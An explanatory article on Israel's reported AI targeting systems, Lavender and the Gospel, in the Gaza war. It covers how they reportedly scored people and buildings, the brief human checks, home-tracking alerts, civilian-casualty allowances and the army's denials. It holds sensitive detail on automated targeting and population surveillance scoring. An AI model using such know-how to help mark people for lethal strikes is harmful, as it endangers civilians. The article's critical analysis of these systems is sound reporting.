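# Israel's AI targeting systems Lavender and the Gospel in the Gaza war

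## The shortage of targets and the Gospel

The Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) and Lavender are software systems that Israeli military intelligence used in the Gaza war to propose targets. The Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender reportedly scores individual Palestinians by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The army calls Lavender a database and disputes much of what officers have told reporters. The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed roughly 1,200 people by the Israeli government's count. By the end of 2024, Gaza's health ministry had put the Palestinian death toll at 45,000, a figure that does not separate fighters from civilians.

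Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems, which give information or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision. The laws of war therefore still bind whoever approves a strike, and three rules matter most here. Distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm before attacking.

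### Where the accounts come from

Most of what the public knows comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He writes for +972 Magazine, a nonprofit that Palestinian and Israeli journalists run together, and for Local Call, its Hebrew sister site. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on conversations with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, Palestinian testimony and official statements. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published the following April, draws on the accounts of six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. +972 shared these accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The film NAZA added further accounts in September 2026.

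According to *+972 and Local Call*, a profile by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Abraham sorts his sources into two groups. Some joined up after 7 October and came to feel they had taken part in crimes. Others see nothing wrong with what they did and talk when he calls them. The second group makes the reporting somewhat more credible, because people who approve of a policy have little reason to make it look bad. But readers cannot check who said what, and several of the seven sources from 2023 were describing earlier operations.

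Israeli outlets must also submit stories about the army to a military censor. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, said that the censor blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700 others, and that both figures more than doubled in 2024. He worries more about the stories that reporters never start because they expect the censor to block them. The censor, rather than the sources, may be responsible for some of the missing technical detail in the published accounts.

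### An air force without targets

A target bank is an army's stock of approved targets that it has not yet attacked. Filling one by hand is slow. Dwoskin (2024) described the process before automation in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation. Analysts linked each target to a particular tunnel or apartment floor, confirmed it with at least two independent sources and kept the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

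Aircraft could strike targets much faster than analysts could find them. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), which retired American officers wrote for a Washington institute that promotes military cooperation with Israel, reports a less severe shortage. It says the army used up much of its pre-war list during the eleven days of fighting in May 2021, then found several hundred new targets within days, work that could once have taken a year.

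By then the army had reorganised its targeting. Aviv Kochavi ordered a General Staff Targeting Directorate when he became chief of staff in 2019, and its new centre gave priority to Gaza, according to IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019). The directorate was meant to help the army acquire targets faster, and to apply military intelligence's data science and machine learning to the job for the first time. Tamir Hayman, then head of military intelligence, promised quality as well as quantity.

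A 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, by a "Brigadier General Y.S.," made a more sweeping case for automation. Abraham confirmed that the author was the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch. The commander, Yossi Sariel, argued that people were a "human bottleneck" in wartime, both in locating new targets and in approving them. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes him imagining 80,000 targets ready before combat and 1,500 new ones on every day of a war, about as many as Israel struck in the whole of the 2021 conflict.

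Finding a target is intelligence work, and few people would object to doing it faster. Faster approval is more open to objection, because an officer and a lawyer apply distinction and proportionality at that stage. An army can speed it up only by checking faster or checking less. The book is a proposal and does not prove what the army later did, but its author was in a position to act on it. He took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021 and, The Washington Post reported, championed the Gospel. Two people familiar with the operation told the newspaper that the target bank ran low again after October 2023, and that the army turned to the Gospel to refill it.

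### From surveillance data to a recommendation

The army has never hidden the Gospel's existence. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2023) found from the military's own posts that Unit 8200 developed the system and that it won an innovation award in 2020. In a statement of 2 November 2023, which Just Security quotes, the army said it used the system to "produce targets at a fast pace" through "rapid and automatic extraction of intelligence". According to the army, the software makes a recommendation, and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on. Other information about the system comes from interviews or inference.

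No official has published a list of the system's input data. Blaise Misztal of JINSA, whom the army briefed in 2021, told Brumfiel that the data probably include phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensor readings. The Washington Post's sources added intercepted communications, social media profiles and lists of known contacts, all kept in a central store that soldiers call "the pool". The two accounts overlap enough that they are probably broadly right, but nobody outside the army knows how much weight the system gives each type of data.

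More is known now than in 2023 about what happens to the data next. The newspaper's sources described the Gospel as an umbrella over hundreds of narrower algorithms, and an analyst can query their estimates in one place. One image-recognition tool compares satellite pictures taken over years and flags tiny changes in farmland, which may mean that Hamas has buried a launcher or dug a tunnel there. A former military leader said that it cut a week's work to half an hour. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the Gospel probably uses "positive unlabeled learning", a method that trains software on some confirmed examples and a large mass of unsorted ones. It is guessing by analogy with a tool for scoring people that an officer of Unit 8200 had described in a public talk.

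The Gospel produces a proposed target with its location. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told Brumfiel that this might be a fighter, a rocket launcher or a command post, whereas Human Rights Watch and +972 describe a system for buildings and other structures. An analyst accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is accepted, a senior officer places it in the target bank, and the directorate can send it to aircraft, to ships or, through a phone app named Pillar of Fire, to ground commanders. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* describes a separate program for planning the strike, Fire Factory, which calculates munitions and proposes a schedule.

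The army said in its statement that the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high match would be reassuring mainly if analysts worked from the raw intelligence before seeing the recommendation. One source from the directorate told +972 Magazine that his unit worked through a checklist, without time to study a target in depth, and that superiors judged it by how many targets it produced. According to The Washington Post, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet each proposal from the Gospel and Lavender. They could open the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders reading the resulting reports could not tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

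*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, called it unlikely that the army had a system as sophisticated and autonomous as press reports implied. The later description of a search tool on top of many narrow models fits that assessment fairly well, but does not show how much the analysts added.

### Four kinds of target

The sources for the November 2023 report sorted everything that Israeli aircraft struck in Gaza into four rough categories:

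- Tactical targets are the ordinary military ones, such as armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers and headquarters.
- Underground targets are mainly Hamas's tunnels. Many run beneath homes, which may collapse when a bomb hits the tunnel.
- Power targets (*matarot otzem*) are high-rises and residential towers in city centres, and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.
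- Family homes, or "operatives' homes", are residences that the army destroys in order to kill one suspected member of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

Power targets raise the clearest problem of distinction. Three sources who had planned or carried out such strikes in earlier operations told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One recalled orders to look for high-rises where half a floor could be attributed to the group, and called the floor an excuse. If that is right, the building's military use was the justification for a strike intended to harm civilian life. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said all the attacks had a legitimate military target.

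By the army's own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets, compared with nine in the whole 2021 conflict. The sources said that until 2023, protocol allowed such strikes only on empty buildings. +972 and Local Call found that the army then brought down at least two residential high-rises without warning.

The Gospel's role in this is less clear. Human Rights Watch wrote, citing media reports, that the system identifies targets in all these categories. But the original article uses the categories to describe the bombing as a whole, and the only Gospel output it specifies is a stream of recommendations to attack the homes of suspected operatives. Each file included a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians the army expected to kill. An official who had worked on earlier operations said that in his time the army did not regularly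 mark the homes of junior members for bombing. Nobody has published how many of the 1,329 power targets began as a software recommendation.

### Generated, approved, struck

The figures quoted about the Gospel measure different things. Kochavi gave the best-known pair of figures in June 2023, after he retired, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. Early in the war, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported a production rate for the directorate.

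| Figure | Period | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 a year | Before the directorate | New targets generated in Gaza | Kochavi, to Ynetnews |
| 100 a day, half of them attacked | May 2021 | New targets generated | Kochavi, to Ynetnews |
| About 200 of 1,500 | May 2021 | Targets struck, and the part that came from the Gospel | Brumfiel, from army and press figures |
| 450 | May 2021 | Targets struck with the help of data science | A Unit 8200 commander, in The Washington Post |
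| About 150 a day | To early November 2023 | Targets the directorate generated | Ynetnews |
| More than 12,000 | To early November 2023 | "Identified" or "struck", depending on the outlet | The army |
| 15,000 | To 10 November 2023 | Targets struck | The army, in +972 Magazine |

Kochavi's "machine" was the whole directorate, with its hundreds of officers and soldiers, not just the Gospel. While still chief of staff, he had made a much smaller claim, reported by JNS, that the army now generated as many targets in a month as it used to in a year. His baseline of 50 targets a year is also hard to reconcile with the more than 5,000 that Israel struck in 2014. Mimran estimated that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, so Kochavi may have been describing roughly one team's output.

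The figures for 2021 also conflict. A hundred targets a day for eleven days, with half of them attacked, would come to about 550 strikes, compared with 450 in the Unit 8200 talk and 200 in Brumfiel's account. Software was involved in anywhere from an eighth to roughly a third of the strikes in that conflict, depending on which figure is right.

The 12,000 figure is the least clear, because sources disagree on whether it counts targets identified or targets struck. The Guardian, in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, wrote that the targets division had identified that many. The Times of Israel reported that the army said it had struck them. Ynetnews used one verb in its headline and the other in its text. "Struck" seems the better reading, since the army reported 15,000 targets attacked about a week later. At 150 a day, the directorate would have generated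 only around 4,000 new targets by the start of November, so most of the 12,000 probably came from the pre-war bank or elsewhere.

None of these figures show how many recommendations people approved or rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review filtered out. Kochavi said that half of the 2021 targets were not attacked, but analysts may have rejected those targets, or the fighting may have stopped before they could be attacked.

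### The missing record of rejected targets

For a time the army could not have supplied that number itself. In JINSA's 2021 assessment, American officers found that the system lacked data on what is *not* a target. Analysts had examined intelligence and decided that some candidates were not targets, but nobody had kept records of those decisions. The finding is more credible because the same officers admired the targeting effort and judged that Israel had complied with the laws of war.

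Software that learns to recognise launch sites needs examples both of launch sites and of things that only look like them. Analysts produced examples of the second kind whenever they rejected a target, but the army discarded them. A program trained only on accepted targets learns what past targets had in common but very little about how to tell them from lookalikes. It will tend to flag too much, and its developers have no sound way to measure how often it is wrong. JINSA's assessment also praised a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms improved as they took in more data, but without the rejections, that cycle could just as easily entrench old mistakes.

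Methods such as positive unlabeled learning exist for such data, but they depend on assumptions about the unsorted cases that still need testing. Until the army rebuilt the record, the analyst reviewing each recommendation was the main safeguard against a false alarm. Misztal told Brumfiel in December 2023 that two years had passed and that the army had "hopefully" fixed the problem. The army did not respond directly to NPR's questions about the system.

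## How Lavender marked people and how a mark led to a strike

Lavender proposed people as targets, while the Gospel proposed buildings. In April 2024 Abraham described the steps between Lavender marking a person and the army bombing a house. His six sources had all worked with AI targeting during the war, and much of the detail about Lavender comes from one of them, a senior officer he calls B. Meyer (2024) summarised the account for Fortune in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* and noted that the magazine could not verify it. The army denies using any AI system to identify fighters.

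### A wider definition of a target

In earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer had to confirm the man's rank from several pieces of evidence, find his address and phone, and know when he was home. The list had a few dozen names. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. According to B., intelligence did not know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them. The army therefore needed software to identify them.

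In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses the reported process as an illustration without assuming the report is accurate. He treats the decision about who counts as a lawful target as the first stage at which a civilian can be listed by mistake. If the army defines that category too broadly, even a perfect classifier will mark the wrong people.

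### Learning from known members

Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software picked out features that these people shared, then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100.

Nobody has published the list of features Lavender uses. The best guide is the 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, which describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. His examples of features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. People choose the features at first, he wrote, and the machine later finds more by itself. Once a war has forced hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, changing phones or addresses is very weak evidence that someone is a fighter.

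Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender was trained by positive unlabeled learning, and suspects the same of the Gospel. Software trained in this way can only measure how closely each person resembles the confirmed members. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak also believe that Lavender was trained by this method. They discussed their paper on Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. The Unit 8200 officer who described such a tool in a 2023 lecture said that it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or a closely related system.

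Abraham's sources described the rating as the likelihood that a person was a militant, whereas Rehak described it as a statistical similarity converted to a scale. These are different measures because civilians far outnumber militants, so a person can closely resemble known militants and still probably be a civilian. A rating of 80 means an 80% chance only if about 80 in every 100 people with that rating are militants, and no one has reported testing whether they are.

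People inside the army also disputed the training examples. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender complained that it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Civil defence workers call colleagues, answer emergencies and move around for reasons unrelated to fighting. Software that learns from their phone records will give high ratings to other people with similar patterns of calls and movement. Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left, counts as an operative. The army had to answer those questions before it could train Lavender, which then applied the answers to the whole population.

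### The threshold and the length of the list

Officers choose a cut-off rating, and everyone above it goes on the target list. Four of the sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the cut-off. On days without enough targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at his unit for more. When the army broadened its definition of an operative, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. B. thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them because they did not really endanger soldiers.

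B.'s figure of 37,000 was a peak, the length of the list at one setting, but later writers have often left this out. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) and an article from the Lieber Institute both state that Lavender generated at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks, which turns the peak into a minimum and suggests a running total.

Andersin explains a trade-off in facial recognition that applies to any scoring system. A high cut-off misses more of the people the army is looking for, while a low one includes more people who merely resemble them. If the army lowers the cut-off because the day's list is too short, it adds the least certain identifications.

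### What "90% accurate" means

At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it had correctly identified Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases. The army then gave general approval to use Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

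Lavender's "10% error" is usually taken to mean that 10% of its 37,000 marks were wrong, which would be 3,700 people. That reading is probably right, but the phrase can mean very different things.

In an invented example, a population of 2.3 million includes 30,000 fighters. A test catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else. It marks 27,000 fighters and 22,700 others, so about 46% of the people on its list are not fighters. The test looks good on both measures, but its list is bad because 1% of a very large group is a lot of people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap. Lowering the cut-off for marking someone makes the problem worse. If the test then catches 95% of fighters and wrongly marks 2% of the others, the list gains 1,500 fighters and 22,700 non-fighters.

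With the same invented population, the reported 10% could mean any of the following:

| Meaning of "10% error" | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|
| One in ten people on the list is not a fighter | 3,700 on a list of 37,000 |
| The software marks one in ten non-fighters | 227,000 |
| The software misses one in ten fighters | Impossible to tell from this figure |

The figure fits best as the share of marked people who were not fighters, since the staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already marked. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft called it a "10% false positive rate", which in statistics means the share of all non-fighters who were wrongly marked. That cannot be right here, because it would put six times as many civilians on the list as the list had names. Even the first meaning implies an impressive performance, because to put only 3,700 non-fighters on the list, the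 software could wrongly mark no more than about one in 600 of them.

The list may have been less accurate than the 90% figure suggests. If the staff checked 300 names, the sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which would put the number of wrong marks between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. A bigger problem is that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. If they counted civil defence workers as operatives, as the training data reportedly did, they would have recorded those mistakes as correct. The figure also applies only to the cut-off in use at the time, which officers later lowered.

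### Twenty seconds a name

After the approval, the sources said, the only check on a junior target's identity was whether he was male. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list meant the software had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checked dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He also mentioned how quickly one can tell a man's voice from a woman's, which suggests that the check involved listening to calls.

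The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked, or a wife now using her husband's phone, but not a male civilian. B. said most of the mistakes came from phones that a target had given to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Other sources mentioned relatives of militants, and residents who shared a militant's name and nickname. The check would miss most of these people because it tested only whether a person was male.

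Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which ten officers could get through in three working days. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent a full hour on each name and finished in 37 days. The army would have had to take those analysts from other work and accept a slower campaign, so the short check reflects a choice about priorities as well as a shortage of time.

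Some officers defended that choice. One said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower, and that the army had to live with the margin of error. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, since grieving people do make bad judgements, but assessing it would require the error rate of human analysts doing the same job in the same weeks, which nobody has published. His argument also supports using the software alongside a careful reviewer at least as well as it supports cutting the review to 20 seconds.

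The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own routine. More of the sources said that checking a target's sex was the only required step. The army says an analyst must examine every target independently.

### The alert

After Lavender marked a man, the air force still needed his location. According to the sources, the army's surveillance systems could automatically link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house. Several programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, then tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details.

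The officers said they preferred to attack men at home because it was easier, and A. said the system was built to look for them there. In the first two weeks the officers entered several thousand people into it, including Hamas's special forces unit, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said he later added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that nobody senior had made it.

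The sources differ on how long the mass bombing of junior members lasted. E. said that it went on for only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But the general approval came about two weeks into the war, and another source said that a few weeks later, after ground forces had entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the approval came as the campaign was ending, and most of the 37,000 were never in much danger from it. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

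Tracking adds more errors. Human Rights Watch argues that a phone is a poor proxy for a person because people in a war change numbers and devices, and that neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS is precise enough on its own to locate someone for an attack. The sample check probably missed these errors because it tested whether the man Lavender named was a real member of Hamas, not whether he or someone else, such as his brother, was carrying his phone.

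### Estimating who was at home

Before a strike, officers needed a collateral damage estimate. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house. The sources said that software now estimated the number of pre-war residents from the building's size and a list of occupants, then reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who appeared to have left. If half had left, the software counted a house of ten people as having five. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the estimate.

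An estimate based on a neighbourhood average can be accurate for the neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for almost every house in it. Families tend to leave together, so when half of them go, many houses are empty and many others are still full. The average would also tend to be too low for the houses that the army bombed, because the tracking software had just indicated that a resident was at home, and his family was then more likely than the neighbours to be there too. Displaced relatives raised the true number further. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

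The underlying data may have been old as well. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish that the strike software used these figures. It also warned that phone data is a bad measure of who has left, because power cuts and damaged networks can make people who stayed appear absent.

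### Bombs and allowances

Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets marked by Lavender, to save the expensive ones. This spared some men who lived in high-rises, because killing them would have needed a precise bomb that could destroy a single floor. In a low building, the army could collapse the whole house on everyone inside. C. said that if a strike did not go ahead, officers moved on to the next target, with "another 36,000 waiting".

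The estimate then had to fall within a fixed limit. One source said that officers could kill up to 20 civilians for each junior fighter, and another said up to 15. B.'s account may explain the difference. He said that the limit was 15 in the first week, though officers barely counted then, and that it dropped to five and later rose again. When it was five, he said, his unit often could not attack if the whole family was home, so the limit did prevent some strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* makes a similar point against Abraham's later film, noting that his own 2024 report described bombing as "subject to an examination of collateral damage". But the limit could only restrain the army if the count was right, and the count depended on the neighbourhood averages. According to the sources, officers also applied the limit without weighing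 each man's military importance.

The allowance was a ceiling, and strikes across the list cannot normally have killed that many civilians. Fifteen civilians for each of 37,000 people would come to 555,000 deaths, but Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths from all attacks in the first six weeks. The army must have bombed only a small part of the list, or usually killed far fewer people than it allowed, or both. Households often died together. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half, came from 1,340 families. That is consistent with a policy of bombing homes, though it does not show which strikes began with Lavender.

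Sources reported much higher figures for senior commanders. B. said officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians in the 2 December 2023 strike that the army said was aimed at Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander. Another source said the army authorised killing about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October, although it knew only his approximate location. For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission in that campaign, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero.

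### Between the alert and the bomb

Hours could pass between locating a target and bombing the house. One source said the army located a man at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he and his family had moved to another house, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the intended target was not there. One of them said officers sometimes checked the target's location again and sometimes relied on his having been there in the last few hours.

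+972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), an article by the directors of the film, reports that the target turned out to be absent "in many cases", but gives no number or rate. The film draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, four times as many sources as the 2024 report. The two sets of witnesses may overlap, because the directors had already published some of that testimony in earlier investigations.

These later errors add to Lavender's own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of marks are right, that 80% of the phones are still with their owners, and that 80% of the men are still at home when the bomb falls. If these three chances are independent, about 58% of strikes would hit a house with the intended fighter in it.

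The army could have measured the real figure with a damage assessment, as it did after such strikes in earlier wars, when it listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. The sources said that it dropped this step for junior targets to save time, and that officers learned only whether the building had blown up. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the army had used AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. Without the assessments, officers could not know how many of the men they targeted had died, and nobody could use the results to correct Lavender's ratings.

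## What the army denies and what other evidence shows

The army has responded to these accounts repeatedly since April 2024, mostly by describing its rules. The officers described what they did, so both sides could be telling the truth on some points.

### The army's statements, 2024 to 2026

The army denied the Lavender report on 3 April 2024, the day it came out, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it had no AI system for identifying terrorists or predicting who might be one. It said the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and it rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Four days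 later, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations, according to UPI (2024).

The army's fullest account is *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the IDF (2024) published that June and updated on 19 October 2026. It says the Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. The analyst then examines the evidence, an intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike, according to the army. It also says Lavender organises existing intelligence about people, and that appearing in it is not enough to make someone a target. The army called the claim that either tool selects targets autonomously "completely false".

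In December 2024 the army told The Washington Post that claims its AI endangered lives were "off the mark" and that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage". Ynetnews also carried this reply in *'Man replaced by machine'*. An Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post that the tools did not make decisions autonomously. The Jerusalem Post wrote in its summary of the Washington Post investigation that a senior officer signs off on the recommendations that analysts accept.

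The IDF rejected the allegations in the film NAZA on 11 September 2026, the day after it premiered in Venice. It said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served, that junior soldiers could not know national strategy, and that only people select and approve strikes. On 14 September it denied approving a strike expected to kill as many as 500 civilians. Ynetnews' *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) quotes the army as saying that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll "anything near that number".

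A longer rebuttal followed on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, gives its seven points:

- Army directives distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid deliberate attacks on civilians.
- The army never approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians or close to that number.
- AI has never independently selected targets.
- Directives never gave automatic authorisation to put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.
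- Lavender is a database that helps analysts, not a list of targets approved for attack.
- An evacuation warning does not permit strikes that disregard the civilians who stay.
- The army assesses the results of its strikes, including harm to civilians.

### Whether Lavender marks people

Lavender's database could hold a score for every person in it, but the army has not said whether it does, how many people it covers, or whether officers worked down a list sorted by score. The army did deny trying to predict who is a terrorist, but that denial is hard to reconcile with one of its own officers' public remarks before the war.

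In February 2023 the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced as Colonel Yoav, spoke at a Tel Aviv University conference. The Guardian reported on the talk in April 2024. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system that "knows how to locate dangerous people" when given a list of people already incriminated. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the software starts with known groups, works out their personal contacts, calculates relevant features and produces a ranking. He credited the new digital methods with helping to produce 200 new targets in the May 2021 war. Yoav was promoting his unit's work and may have exaggerated how well the system performed, but he had no obvious reason to describe a kind of tool the army did not have.

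The talk is inconclusive. Press reports from the time do not mention him naming Lavender, and Ynetnews quoted him as saying that the system picked out rocket commanders from "a large pool of known militants". That is a much narrower task than finding unknown members among 2.3 million people. The army's denial could also be literally true if it had stopped using the tool by April 2024, or if it does not count a ranking as an identification.

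Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender, which dates from 2020, did score people by how likely they were to be militants. They listed much the same features as the 2021 book and added that a person's score could rise if his name appeared in Hamas's own files. That helps reconcile the two accounts, because a cross-referencing database checks names against captured files in just this way, and software can then turn the matches into a score.

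The three people are anonymous, and some may also have spoken to Abraham. Even so, their accounts and the talk together make it likely that Lavender scored people, whatever the army calls it. There is much less evidence from outside Abraham's reporting about how officers used the scores, and especially about the changing cut-off.

### Who decides

The army insists that "artificial intelligence has never independently selected targets", but Abraham's sources did not claim in 2024 that it had. Those officers said that a person approved every name, though B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each. The army's statement can be true even if officers approved nearly everything the software proposed.

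The army also stresses that intelligence officers identify targets and commanders decide whether to strike them. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles already in flight when civilians appeared near the strike zone.

Those later stages can detect civilians near a target. They are less likely to detect that an analyst has mistaken a civilian for the target, because the commander usually has to rely on intelligence for the man's identity. The reports that reached commanders often did not show which findings came from software, and a former senior official told The Washington Post that even the people writing them may not have known.

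Balmer (2026) reports for Reuters, in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, that the army drew on data from thousands of hacked mobile phones. Officers in NAZA said that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger an attack. A person could still have approved each of those attacks, as the army insists.

### How thorough the check was

Here the army relies almost entirely on its directives. Three of its seven points in October 2026 begin with "Binding IDF directives". The June 2024 account likewise describes a standing procedure that all intelligence officers must follow. Such rules are relevant evidence, since officers train on them and can face discipline for breaking them, but an army under pressure for targets may not follow even a strict procedure. The army has not said how long analysts spent on each name, how many suggestions they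 rejected, or whether a sample check led to general approval of Lavender's lists.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, obtained internal documents and found that officers had argued inside the army about whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. By October 2023, 60% of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. The unit had lost Arabic experts and removed officers who criticised its adoption of AI. Former commanders privately worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" under Sariel.

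Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb. An internal audit found that the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit and had trouble with other slang. An analyst with good Arabic could correct such a mistake by listening to the call, but checking the speaker's sex would not reveal it. After 7 October the unit reportedly recruited more Arabic speakers, some of them to evaluate the AI systems, which suggests that its leaders saw the weakness.

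Most of these sources are anonymous. Some blame the failure to foresee the Hamas attack on Sariel's enthusiasm for technology, so they may be inclined to think badly of the software in general. The sources describe a unit where officers were more likely to make cursory checks, but they do not show how often this happened.

Abraham's sources also said that the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets. The army said in October 2026 that it does assess its strikes, and that these assessments had prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents. It did not say what share of strikes it assessed, or whether that share fell in the first weeks of the war.

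### How many civilians officers could put at risk

The New York Times published the best evidence on this question in December 2024. According to the Australian newspaper Country News, it interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose or vet targets. The investigation found that, immediately after the 7 October attack, the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The army also removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk, according to a Reuters summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

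The American Jewish newspaper The Forward cited one case that shows the change. In 2014 a senior Islamic Jihad commander survived an attack because the army gave warnings to protect civilians. In 2023 the army killed him without a warning, along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note by Airwars, the London conflict monitor whose data the newspaper used, mentions 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. However, death tolls do not show what officers had expected.

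The army told The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October and that its methods remained lawful. In January 2025 the IDF (2025) published a reply to "select claims", complaining of inaccuracies and missing context. Its denial of October 2026 is narrower than it may first appear, because allowing an officer to approve strikes that risk up to 20 civilians sets a ceiling, which is different from automatic permission to kill 20. The Jerusalem Post draws the same distinction in defending the army. It accepts that there are formulas for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but writes that they never lead to automatic approval.

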